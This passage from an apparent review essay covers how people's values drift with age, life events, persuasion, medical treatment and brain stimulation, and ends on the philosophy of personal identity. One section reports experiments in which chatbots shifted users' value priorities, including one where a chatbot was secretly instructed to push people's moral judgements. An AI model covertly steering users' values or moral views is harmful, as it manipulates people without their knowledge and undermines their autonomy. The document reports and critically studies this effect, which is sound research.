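Age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. A researcher can therefore add any number to a (the effect of age), subtract it from p (the effect of calendar year) and add it to g (the effect of birth year), and the equation will still predict exactly the same scores. For example, suppose security rises by 0.02 points with each year of age, so a = 0.02, and p and g are zero. The data would look the same if ageing had no effect, each calendar year raised everyone's score by 0.02, and people born a year later started 0.02 lower. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by collecting more data unless they also make a further assumption.

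Panel studies can still narrow down the explanations for an age difference. Older people score lower on hedonism in cross-sectional surveys, but at least in the Netherlands, the gap seems to be between generations. People born before about 1960, in harder economic times, have probably always valued pleasure less. When Leijen and colleagues followed four generations for twelve years, the older generations started lower and no generation's score changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a slight rise as people aged. Neither study found the decline that Schwartz, as reported by Bardi and colleagues, suggested would occur in old age because duller senses offer less physical pleasure.

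Panel studies are weaker at separating the effects of ageing from those of historical period. Nearly everyone in the German study was born between 1965 and 1978 and was therefore about 30 to 43 during the 2008 financial crisis, so the effects of the crisis are hard to tell apart from those of reaching that age. In the Netherlands, every generation but the oldest came to value security more. Leijen and colleagues suggest that events in those years may have contributed, including the financial crisis, an attack on the royal family in 2009 and a mass shooting in a shopping centre in 2011.

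The two Dutch teams also disagree about why age groups differ, with one pointing mainly to generation and the other mainly to age. Leijen and colleagues measured each person's age relative to their generation's average, so any gap between two generations' averages counts as a generational difference. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used each person's age on joining along with ten birth groups. Because new members kept joining, they could compare people who had reached the same age in different years. They also adjusted for unemployment and economic growth, and left out 2020 because of the pandemic. Their approach is more flexible, but it assumes that unemployment and growth capture most of what was happening in the country. The changes within individuals, on which the teams mostly agree, are a better guide to drift than either explanation of why age groups differ.

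Age differences and changes within people can point in opposite directions, even in the same panel. Older participants in New Zealand rated conservation more highly than younger ones did, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that the same participants' ratings of it fell over the three years. Their ratings of the other three broad groups of values also fell, so they may have marked everything a little lower the second time.

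### Opposite trends inside one category

Most of these results concern broad categories, and a category can stay stable while its parts change in opposite directions. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had taken a *Time* magazine quiz to learn which Star Wars character they resembled. They found, as mentioned earlier, that older people value respect more and proper behaviour less.

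The researchers tried to predict people's ages from their values at three levels of detail. The four broad groups of values accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in age, the ten basic values about 10 per cent and the twenty individual questions about 12 per cent. Given two people chosen at random, a model using the broad groups picked the older one about 56 per cent of the time, and a model using the individual questions about 62 per cent.

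The broad groups predicted age less well partly because they combined values with opposite trends. Within self-enhancement, achievement predicted a younger age and power predicted an older one. Within openness to change, hedonism predicted a younger age, while self-direction and stimulation predicted an older one. Even within benevolence, wanting to help people predicted a younger age and attending to others' needs predicted an older one.

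Each prediction compares people who gave the same answers about everything else, which can reverse a simple trend. For instance, average self-transcendence rose slightly with age, but higher self-transcendence predicted a younger age once the model held the other three groups of values constant. The study shows that broad scores can hide differences, but a single question is an unreliable measure, and the participants' average age was 27.5. Because the study is cross-sectional, it also can't show that anyone's values changed.

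### When one value changes, others follow

Bardi and colleagues asked whether a person's values change independently or in a pattern. They predicted that the changes would follow Schwartz's circle, so that when one value rose, its neighbours would rise slightly and the opposite values would fall. Someone who comes to value both obedience and independence will keep having to choose between them. The researchers argue that the discomfort of these choices should eventually lead her to value one of them less.

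The researchers tested each of four groups twice and subtracted each person's first score on each value from the second. They then plotted the values, placing those that tended to change together close to one another, and checked whether the order around the plot matched the circle.

| Sample | Gap between tests | Departures from the circle's order |
|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils in and around Germany, average age 15 | 9 months | Two pairs of neighbours swapped |
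| 129 British students, average age 20 | 1 year | One pair swapped; achievement out of place |
| 119 British students, average age 20 | 3 months | One pair swapped; stimulation near tradition and conformity |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | One pair swapped; concern for social justice near security |

The match is close, since a random order would have produced many more departures. The researchers had centred the first three groups' scores, but centring alone would not have put the falls opposite the rises on the circle. The Australians' scores did not need centring, but their questionnaire also forced trade-offs, because it asked them to pick the most and least important values from a list.

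The two dimensions of the plot accounted for only 33 to 36 per cent of the variation in change, which is a bigger limitation. The rest was measurement error or change that did not fit the circle. Because there were only two tests, moods could also explain some of the pattern, since a person who feels anxious at the second test may rate both security and conformity higher. Vecchione and colleagues found the same circular pattern over eight years with three tests, and the 2025 study of teenagers found it among nineteen narrower values. These results make moods a less likely explanation.

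If this pattern holds for the donor from the first section, she would probably lose interest in novelty as she grew more concerned for her family's security, and she might become more attached to custom. Her opinions might also shift. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that values and social attitudes predicted later changes in each other. This was most often true of attitudes to marriage and income equality, and least often of attitudes to foreigners and euthanasia.

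### Life events

Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) contrast two hypotheses about adult values. Under the "age stability" hypothesis, values stay much the same after people grow up, while under the "situational influence" hypothesis, new events and experiences keep changing them. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026) describes a life event, in the developmental sense, as a transition that disrupts a person's daily life and that the person knows they are going through.

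Bardi and colleagues gave the Australian adults in their study a list of 33 events, each scored for how disruptive it was likely to be, from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points had changed their values more over the two years, but the correlation was only 0.25. Older people had changed less, though this correlation was weaker, at −0.15. Together, events and age accounted for about 8 per cent of the differences in how much people's values changed.

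Tradition was the only single value that changed more in people whose lives were more disrupted. It rose in some and fell in others, so group averages would not have shown the change. The researchers suggest that a shock makes some people more devout and leads others to abandon their faith.

An event can be associated with certain values for two reasons. People with those values may have chosen the event (self-selection), or the event may have changed people's values (socialisation). To tell these apart, researchers need to measure values before the event or very soon after it begins.

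When people's values suit their work or training, it is mostly because they chose a setting that matched the values they already had. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions*, followed police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. All three groups had values that suited their new setting from early on. Smallenbroek and colleagues interpret the police results as showing that recruits who already held certain values strongly were more likely to develop them further in training. If so, selection and socialisation reinforce each other.

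Migration changes more of a person's life at once, and the Polish migrants showed the clearest signs of socialisation. A Finnish team led by Jan-Erik Lönnqvist had a better design for answering the question because it tested people of Finnish descent in Russia before they moved to Finland and again afterwards. Several of their values shifted after the move, but a later follow-up found that these values had begun to shift back, which the team called a rebound effect. If the team had tested the migrants only once after the move, in the first year, the change would have looked more lasting than it was.

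Parenthood could plausibly change people's values, and Leijen and colleagues suggest it as one reason why Millennials changed most. Comparing parents with childless people of the same age cannot test this, because people who want children may already care more about family and stability. Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018) followed people into parenthood and found that new mothers moved towards conservation values but new fathers did not. If that result holds up, the change may come more from how each parent spends the day than from having a child.

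People don't choose a war or a pandemic because it fits their values, so self-selection is less of a problem. But everyone in the country goes through it, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Bardi and colleagues describe a study that found security was more important to people after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level. That study compared different groups of people at each time. They also cite a count of words in American newspapers, which mentioned security more often at the start of the Second World War and during the Cold War. The word count is only indirect evidence of what readers valued.

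*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) used an Australian panel that was already under way, and found that conservation rose and openness to change fell when COVID-19 arrived. Ageing cannot explain a shift within a few months. What happened after 2001 gives reason to ask whether the shift lasted.

Economic conditions may have a similar influence. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that when Dutch unemployment was higher, people rated every value lower and universalism also became less important relative to other values.

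### How much people expect to change

A 25-year-old who pledges a tenth of her income for life is predicting that her values will last. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied such predictions in more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the part about values, people rated how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to them now. Half then rated how important each had been ten years earlier, and the other half predicted how important each would be ten years later.

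The researchers compared people's predictions and memories of how much they changed over the same decade of life. For example, 30-year-olds reported having changed more since 20 than 20-year-olds expected to change by 30. The same gap appeared at other ages, as if people of every age believed they had only recently become the person they would remain. The gap also affected how much people would pay for a concert. On average, they offered $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now.

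People like to think that they have grown, so they may exaggerate how much they changed in the past, and their predictions of future change may be right. To check this, the researchers used data from several thousand American adults who had described their personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured change was close to the change that other people remembered and larger than the change that other people predicted.

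This check concerned personality traits, so no one knows whether people remember changes in their values as accurately. Measurement error also weakens the check, because it inflates the difference between two questionnaires taken ten years apart but has much less effect on a prediction that someone makes minutes after describing herself. People's predictions may therefore fall short of the real change by less than they appear to.

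Haas and Omura (2022) later compared life satisfaction and personality in Americans and Japanese, and found a larger gap between past and predicted change among the Americans. The Americans also tended to see their past more negatively, which suggests that views of the past account for some of the effect. People probably underestimate how much their values will change, but the size of the error is uncertain. Most of those who expect to keep the same main priorities will be right.

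### An estimate of ordinary drift

To judge whether a procedure has changed someone's values, we need to know how much they would have changed without it. The Dutch panel is the best source for this estimate, because the same people answered the same questions seven times.

The average correlation was 0.533 over about two years and 0.441 over twelve. Measurement error should lower both by about the same factor, which cancels out when one is divided by the other:

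0.441 ÷ 0.533 = 0.83

So over ten years, real change alone reduces the correlation to about 0.83, a fall of just under 2 per cent a year. The slower estimate in the table below assumes that this rate also applies to shorter periods.

Correcting the correlations for the questionnaire's reliability, which averaged 0.69 for the seven values with more than one item, gives a faster estimate. This method counts short-lived changes as drift. It also exaggerates drift if agreement between items understates the reliability, as it seems to for other values questionnaires.

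If the spread of scores stays the same, the formula √(2 × (1 − r)) converts a correlation r between true scores into a typical change for one person, in standard deviations. About two thirds of people should change by less than this amount.

| Interval | Slower estimate: correlation | Typical change in one value | Faster estimate: correlation | Typical change in one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.6 |
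| 3 years | 0.94 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| 10 years | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

These figures describe how individuals move relative to the group. The group's average moves much less, by at most about 0.2 standard deviations in ten years at the rates Smallenbroek and Stanciu found.

Other studies support each estimate. People's answers to Schwartz's portraits have an average correlation of about 0.75 after six weeks, when few people's values will have changed. Dividing the Italians' two four-year correlations by 0.75 gives 0.92 and slightly more than 1, which fits the slower estimate. But Bardi and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, which imply drift at least as fast as the faster estimate. Edelmann and colleagues estimate lasting change in opinions and habits at 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, far below both estimates, though they used different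 questions and a different model.

Over one and three years, the slower estimate seems the better guide to lasting change, because the faster one implies that most of the drift happens within the first few months and then almost stops. Over ten years the two estimates are closer, and it is reasonable to expect a given value to change by typically 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. The expected change is larger for adults under 30. The twelve-year correlation was 0.34 among Dutch Millennials, compared with 0.44 for the whole sample. The expected change is probably also larger for someone who has recently emigrated or lost a spouse.

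Even ten years of typical drift would be hard to detect in one person, because it is well below 1.24 standard deviations, the smallest change that two tests on a fairly reliable scale can detect.

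## How persuasion, training and medical treatment change values

People's values ordinarily drift slowly, without anyone directing the change. Experimenters have tried to change values on purpose, usually in sessions of less than an hour, and doctors may change them unintentionally when they treat the brain. A single session can move a group's average rating of a value by about half a standard deviation, but few researchers have checked whether the change lasts. We know even less about how medical treatment affects values, because most studies of it measure mood, personality traits or beliefs instead.

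### An automatic route and an effortful one

Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, explain why values usually stay the same. They think of a value as part of a schema, a mental framework through which a person interprets events. People tend to remember events that fit their schemas and forget or reinterpret events that don't. They also rarely think about their values, so they rarely question them. Something outside the person usually has to start a change.

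On the automatic route, a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. For example, a local flatmate might invite a newcomer to a spa. The newcomer comes from a culture that puts the group first, but she associates the local language with individualism, and hearing it makes her think of the pleasure rather than the cost. Because she doesn't notice this influence, she has little chance to resist it.

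On the effortful route, a person consciously reconsiders what matters to her, perhaps because a course, a job or a long argument with friends has challenged her values. Since she knows what is happening, she can resist. The psychologists Bardi and Goodwin cite experiments in which people who already had reasons for a value did not change it, because they could answer the arguments against it. A very devout person may reject a challenge to tradition without considering it. Bardi and Goodwin therefore doubt that direct persuasion causes much of the value change in everyday life.

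They expect a change by either route to be temporary unless something repeats it. A migrant hears the new language every day, which gradually strengthens the values she associates with it. Someone who has argued herself into a new view may need reminders of her conclusion. Occasionally one event is enough to cause a lasting change, if the person thinks hard about it and connects it with many parts of her life.

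A brief rise in a rating may not be a change in values. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, distinguish making a value more accessible, so that it comes to mind more easily, from making it more important. A song can make someone think of pleasure even if pleasure matters little to her. If the donor from the first section watched a film about a famine, she might rate helping strangers higher that evening only because strangers were on her mind. Researchers could not distinguish the two effects with a questionnaire given straight after the film, but could do so much better with one given a month later.

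### Confronting people with their own rankings

Milton Rokeach, who drew up the lists of terminal and instrumental values, also devised the best-known method of changing them. In his self-confrontation procedure, students ranked a list of values and then heard an interpretation of their rankings. Rokeach told those who had ranked freedom high and equality low that they valued freedom for themselves but not for other people, and that opponents of civil rights ranked the two values furthest apart (Brown, 1972, *Attitude Change and Values*). A student who thought of himself as fair could ease the discomfort this caused by ranking equality higher.

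Rokeach reported that the change lasted for more than a year, and that treated students were more likely than untreated ones to answer a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. The replies are useful evidence because a student who has heard that his ranking resembles a segregationist's has a reason to rank equality higher on the next questionnaire, even if he doesn't value it more. He has less reason to impress an organisation that seems unconnected to the experiment.

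In a thesis on a procedure of this kind, McLellan separated three types of information that it gives people: their own rankings, their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation. Seeing her own ranking might lead a student to reflect, seeing her peers' might lead her to conform, and the interpretation might shame her. A person might approve of one of these causes of change and object to another.

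In 2009 Gregory Maio and colleagues adapted the method to Schwartz's circle. As Russo and colleagues describe the experiment, 175 British students ranked their values, then either did a memory task or saw what they believed was their peers' average ranking. The researchers had invented this ranking and put one of the four broad groups of values at the top. The students who saw it compared it with their own, read a short essay in favour of the top values, and wrote about why their peers might think them so important. Their ratings of those values rose, and their ratings of the opposite values on the circle fell. The fall is informative because a student who only wanted to please the experimenter could have raised the values the essay recommended and left the others alone.

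Thinking about reasons can weaken a value or protect it. Maio and James Olson found in 1998 that students changed their ratings of self-transcendence values after listing reasons why those values were or weren't important to them, apparently because they had never thought about the reasons before. But when Bernard, Maio and Olson asked students to write arguments for or against equality before reading an essay that attacked it, they later rated the importance of equality 0.57 standard deviations higher than a control group did (d = 0.57). If the donor had worked out at 25 why she gave, it might have been harder to persuade her to stop at 40.

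### A half-hour exercise in benevolence

The most promising short intervention comes from Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014), who wanted to make Israeli students care more about others. The exercise took 30 minutes and used both routes:

1. Students read scientific evidence that helping others has benefits and that most people are kinder than others suppose.
2. They ticked the helpful acts they did from a list of common ones, such as offering a friend a suggestion.
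3. They described an occasion on which they had helped someone.
4. They wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important.

A control group did similar tasks about personality. In the first experiment, with 36 students, ratings of self-transcendence rose immediately afterwards (d = 0.53). Another group became more likely to help (d = 0.64). In an experiment with 58 students, the effect on values was still present four weeks later (d = 0.43).

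The average importance of any value in the Dutch panel moved by at most about 0.2 standard deviations over ten years of ordinary ageing. The exercise may have moved the students' average further than that in half an hour, although effect sizes from such different studies are only roughly comparable. The students' average shift was still well below the about 1.24 standard deviations needed to detect a change in any one student.

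The estimates are also rough because each group had only 18 to 29 people. Someone who has just written an essay praising kindness may rate it highly to be consistent, and the control group had written nothing comparable. The four-week result makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect. These experiments don't show whether the change lasted a year.

### Twenty-five experiments

Russo and colleagues collected every peer-reviewed experiment they could find aimed at changing people's values, as defined in Schwartz's theory. They found 25, in 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. Reported effects were small to medium in most of them, and the methods differed widely.

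In one experiment, German teenagers watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up his possessions to live in the wilderness. Their universalism rose (d = 0.40) and their conservation fell (d = 0.53) relative to those of teenagers who had done a puzzle. In another, students familiar with both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures from one culture or the other. Western pictures raised the importance of values with a personal focus (d = 0.40), and Chinese pictures raised the importance of values with a social focus (d = 0.43), but this experiment had no group that saw neutral pictures.

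Thinking about death also changed how people rated concern for others. Participants who usually put their own interests first rated it more highly after thinking about their own death than after recalling a toothache. But if they had first read about an admired student who pursued his own goals, thinking about death lowered their rating.

The only very large effects came from a study of four people who lived in a sealed capsule for 180 days to simulate a space mission. Benevolence rose and universalism fell, each by about two standard deviations. This makes some sense, because the crew depended on one another and saw nobody else. But there was no control group, and four people are too few to establish the size of any effect. The study is therefore weak support for the reviewers' suggestion that adapting to a new life is the most effective way to change values. However, the rebound among Finnish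 migrants suggests that people's values respond to where they live.

Only two of the articles, the benevolence study and one by the Japanese researcher Hirose, followed people for weeks or months. Hirose asked people to imagine how they would feel if they fulfilled each of their values. Their ratings of the values rose at once, but three months later only those for protection of the environment, social justice and social order were still higher. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have kept the last two higher, because public institutions often spoke of justice and order. Chance could also explain why a few ratings stayed higher.

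The true average effect is probably smaller than the review implies. Journals are less likely to publish experiments that fail, and the review left out unpublished work. Seven of the 25 experiments measured values only after the intervention, and most participants were students. Fourteen aimed only at self-transcendence, which most people already consider admirable, so we know much less about whether an hour-long intervention could make someone value power or tradition more.

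### Talking through a dilemma with a chatbot

These experimenters were all trying to change people's values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked whether a conversation could change them even when it was not intended to. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their plan before collecting the data.

Two hundred American adults each gave written advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, in which a person's own interests conflicted with other people's. In one, a 23-year-old who looked after a younger sibling with a learning disability had signed a lease two hours away as the family's finances were getting worse. After each dilemma, participants rated 19 of the 57 portraits in the long version of Schwartz's questionnaire, with no portrait repeated.

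Nobody used AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner", without promoting any value or recommending a decision. The main outcome was how much weight people gave to personal as opposed to social values:

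personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

The 4 and 3 are the numbers of portraits for each group of values, and a score of zero means equal weight on both sides. After the conversation, personal focus rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among chatbot users than in the control group. The differences were d = 0.37 for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT, about as large as the shifts in the experiments that targeted a value directly.

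Most of the shift came from a rise in self-enhancement, as participants came to care more about success. Their uncentred ratings of self-transcendence, or concern for others, hardly changed. The centred scores fell largely because participants marked more of the portraits as like them, which raised the personal average that centring subtracts from each rating.

One dilemma later, the difference from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of this narrowing came from the control group, whose personal focus kept rising, so the chatbot users had not fully returned to where they started. Still, most of the shift had faded by the end of the third dilemma, which took only about six minutes. Bardi and Goodwin would expect this if the conversation had only brought certain values to mind.

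The cause is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues suggest that chatbots reflect the individualism of the Western cultures where companies build them. All three chatbots shifted participants in the same direction, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. People who talked with a chatbot also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task than people who read the summary, and the extra thinking might have been enough to cause the shift. Participants who liked the chatbot more did not shift more.

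Even a shift that lasts a few minutes could matter if the person makes a decision during it. Someone who talked through a medical procedure with a chatbot and signed the consent form straight afterwards might be acting on priorities she would not hold an hour later. The participants were advising strangers, though, and no one knows whether people thinking about their own lives would shift more or less.

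### A chatbot that tries to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, instructed a chatbot to push people's moral judgments in a particular direction and found an effect two weeks later. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does the job badly. After first rating each act, participants had a five-minute conversation and then rated it again.

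In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the person's rating. It argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

| Conversation | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
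| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, though a person may like a chatbot and still notice such an attempt.

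The immediate effect looks real, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way on a second test anyway, because some of them were extreme by accident. The researchers checked for this by looking separately at high and low ratings in the neutral condition. These barely moved during the five-minute chat, which suggests that the chatbot did cause the immediate change. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, which narrowed the gap between the conditions.

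Their overall measure of persuasion has a related problem. For acts the chatbot had argued about, the measure counted any movement towards the middle as a success. For the other acts, it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift towards the middle from above and below partly cancelled out. This mismatch may have contributed to the difference between the conditions after two weeks, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

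The study also measured only judgements about particular cases, which is narrower than its title suggests. A judgement about one manager depends on beliefs as well as values. The researchers had told the chatbot to raise matters such as the person's motives, the pressure they were under, and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who came to believe that the manager had little choice might judge him less harshly without valuing fairness any less. To find a change in values, researchers would need to test whether people also judged new cases differently. Even on the same cases, views about punishment did not change consistently.

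Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by humans. They contrast their two-week effect with research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. Their suggestion is a guess, because their experiment had no human persuader.

The two chatbot studies' results are compatible. Rahman and colleagues measured broad priorities with new questions about a new dilemma, while Teng and colleagues asked people to rate the same eight acts again. A conclusion about a particular case is easier to remember and repeat than a general shift in priorities. The effects of directed persuasion may also last longer than those of an undirected conversation, but testing that would require giving both to similar people and measuring the same outcome.

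### Antidepressants

People who take an antidepressant sometimes say it made them a different person, or made them themselves again. Depression makes such reports hard to interpret. Someone who has lost interest in her friends may regain it on the drug. A questionnaire could record this as a change in her values when she has only recovered the ability to act on them.

The best controlled evidence concerns personality traits. In 2009 Tony Tang and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. To test whether patients' personalities changed or patients merely described themselves more kindly because they felt better, the researchers compared patients on paroxetine with patients on the placebo whose depression had improved by the same amount. Self-reported neuroticism, the tendency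 to feel anxious and low, fell about seven times as much in the paroxetine patients, and self-reported extraversion rose three and a half times as much.

The ratios are large partly because personality hardly changed on the placebo, but the comparison still suggests that improved mood was not the whole explanation. A less anxious person might come to care less about security, or might care about it as much as before but worry less. The trial did not measure values, so we can't tell from it which happened.

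Another experiment tested something closer to moral values. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, which is also an antidepressant, and compared it with a placebo and a different drug. On citalopram, volunteers were more likely to say it was wrong to harm one person to save several, at least when the harm was vivid and direct. Like the chatbot study in Hong Kong, this experiment measured judgements about particular cases. It also tested the volunteers only while the drug was active.

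In a 2017 survey of 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, 46 per cent reported emotional blunting, such as feeling detached or caring less about things than they used to. Depression can also cause blunting, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the drug or the illness was responsible. If a drug did make someone care a little less about everything, centred scores would not show the change, because they measure each value relative to the person's own average.

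### Psychedelics

Psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, have a stronger reputation for changing what people care about, but here too researchers have more often measured traits and beliefs than values.

In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues examined the personality scores of 52 people who had taken a high dose of psilocybin in controlled studies. Openness, which covers imagination, curiosity and a feeling for beauty, rose after the session. Among those who had a mystical experience, it was still higher more than a year later. However, these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants in psychedelic studies can also usually tell when they have taken the drug, and those who expect it to transform them may report that it did. A rise in openness also need not change a person's values, although openness is related to some of them, such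 as valuing freedom of thought.

Political attitudes may also change. Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported in 2018 that depressed patients felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian views a week after treatment with psilocybin. Closeness to nature was still higher 7 to 12 months later. The study had only seven treated patients. Both results are relevant to Schwartz's circle, since concern for nature belongs to universalism and authoritarian views are associated with conservation.

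In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues reported a much larger survey, which asked people about their beliefs before and after they used psychedelics on their own initiative. Many moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards the view that some form of consciousness exists throughout nature, a shift that lasted at least six months. A separate trial comparing psilocybin with an antidepressant found a shift in the same direction. But beliefs can change while values stay the same. Someone who decides that trees are conscious may object to logging because she has always cared about suffering.

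### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. Doctors use it mainly to reduce the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. In psychiatry, where its use is experimental, the purpose may be to change how a patient feels and behaves.

Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, traces the dispute over whether deep brain stimulation changes personality to three interview studies from the early 2000s. Some patients with Parkinson's had trouble adjusting even though the operation had improved their movement, and one said, "I do not feel like myself anymore." Other patients have become hypersexual or apathetic. These reports led to a large philosophical literature on whether stimulation threatens a patient's identity.

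Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen have argued that this literature relies on limited data and is often speculative about how common such changes are and whether stimulation causes them. They still consider the possibility a serious ethical concern. Robyn Bluhm and colleagues argue that extreme cases, such as a patient who becomes manic, are a poor guide to the worries of typical patients, because the two raise different kinds of problems.

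The criticism seems fair about cause. Parkinson's disease can itself change a person as it progresses. Some patients also struggle to live without the illness they and their families had organised their lives around, which researchers call the burden of normality. Doctors also often reduce a patient's Parkinson's drugs after the operation, and those drugs affect motivation. Too high a dose can lead to compulsive gambling or sex, while a sharp reduction can leave a patient apathetic.

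Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because patients with and without stimulation have the same disease. In behavioural results reported in 2018 from a large European trial, impulsive and compulsive behaviour decreased over two years in patients who had stimulation and drugs, compared with patients who had drugs alone. The stimulated patients also took less medication, which probably explains part of the decrease. The results suggest that stimulation does not usually make people more reckless, though a few patients could have got worse even if the average improved. The trial measured behaviour and psychiatric symptoms but did not include a values questionnaire.

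Pugh asks what people mean by these changes and leaves aside how often they happen. Writers on the subject have used six overlapping concepts (personality, identity, autonomy, authenticity, agency and self), often to describe the same cases. One group of researchers who interviewed patients acknowledged that personality, self and identity might differ, but used the words interchangeably.

Suppose a cautious man starts to gamble after an operation. He may have developed a more impulsive temperament. He may still think gambling foolish but be unable to stop, in which case he has lost some control over his actions but kept his values. Or he may now find caution dull and be glad to be rid of it. His wife might say in all three cases that he is not the man she married, but his values have clearly changed only in the third.

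Pugh argues that most of the dispute is about the characteristics that make someone who he is, not whether the patient has literally ceased to exist. He also wants philosophers to help design better studies of these changes, because the concepts involved are ethical. Researchers could distinguish the three versions of the man's story by asking him what he now cares about, whether he approves of it, and whether he can act on it.

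Doctors can adjust the stimulation or switch it off, so its effects are easier to undo than those of most brain surgery. But in one much-discussed Dutch case, the patient could avoid mania only by returning to severe physical disability. Switching off the stimulation also can't undo what a patient did or decided while it was on.

### The interventions compared

"Unknown" in the table marks a point that the studies in that row did not settle.

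| Intervention | What researchers measured | Size of change | How long it lasted | Reversibility | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented peer ranking and essay | Values | Target values rose, opposite values fell | Unknown | Unknown | One randomised experiment with 175 students |
| Half-hour benevolence exercise | Values; helping behaviour | d = 0.53 straight after, 0.43 at four weeks | At least four weeks | Unknown | Small randomised experiments with students |
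| Six months in a sealed capsule | Values | About two standard deviations on two values | Unknown | Unknown | Four people, no control group |
| Undirected talk with a chatbot | Value priorities | d = 0.37 to 0.51 | Minutes | Mostly faded without intervention | Preregistered randomised experiment with 200 adults |
| Chatbot that argues for a view | Moral judgements of particular acts | 0.5 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale straight after | Possibly two weeks | Unknown | 53 people; ratings also drift to the middle unaided |
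| Paroxetine for depression | Traits and mood; not values | Neuroticism fell and extraversion rose more than on placebo | At least during treatment | Unknown | Randomised and placebo-controlled |
| Single dose of citalopram | Moral judgements | More objection to direct harm | Unknown beyond the session | Unknown | Small placebo-controlled experiment |
| Psilocybin or other psychedelics | Traits, attitudes and beliefs | Openness rose; beliefs moved away from physicalism | Six months to over a year in some people | Unknown | Mostly self-selected users or small samples who knew they had taken the drug |
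| Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's | Behaviour, symptoms and patients' own accounts; not values | Unknown for values | Unknown for values | Doctors can switch it off, but may not be able to undo all its effects | Randomised evidence on behaviour; interviews and case reports on the sense of self |

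## Whether a change of values makes someone a different person

The wife of the man who took up gambling after his operation says that he is not the man she married. She might mean that her husband no longer exists and that someone else now lives in his body. More likely, she means that he still exists but has changed a great deal. Or she might mean that he has survived but lost much of what he would have hoped to keep.

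These claims concern three different relations: numerical identity, similarity and what matters in survival. Numerical identity means being the same thing, while similarity, or qualitative identity, means being alike. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, illustrate the difference with billiard balls. Two new black balls may be exactly alike but are still two balls, and a ball painted another colour is still the same ball. Likewise, the gambler can be very unlike his earlier self and still be the man who owes the mortgage.

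What matters in survival is whatever gives a person reason to care about a future person in the way that people care about their own future. It normally accompanies numerical identity, but an imaginary case suggests that it can exist without it. Suppose a machine splits a woman into two people, each with all her memories and values. She can't be numerically identical with both, because she is one person and they are two. Yet the split does not seem as bad for her as death, since either of the two would have carried on her life if the other had not existed. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that what matters in survival is a set of psychological links, which can be stronger or weaker, rather than numerical identity.

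### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit was repairing John Locke's theory that a person is the same person as whoever can remember having her experiences. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* (Wagner, 2022) retells Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century objection to that theory. A boy is flogged for stealing an apple. He grows up to be an officer who remembers the flogging, and later a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because numerical identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

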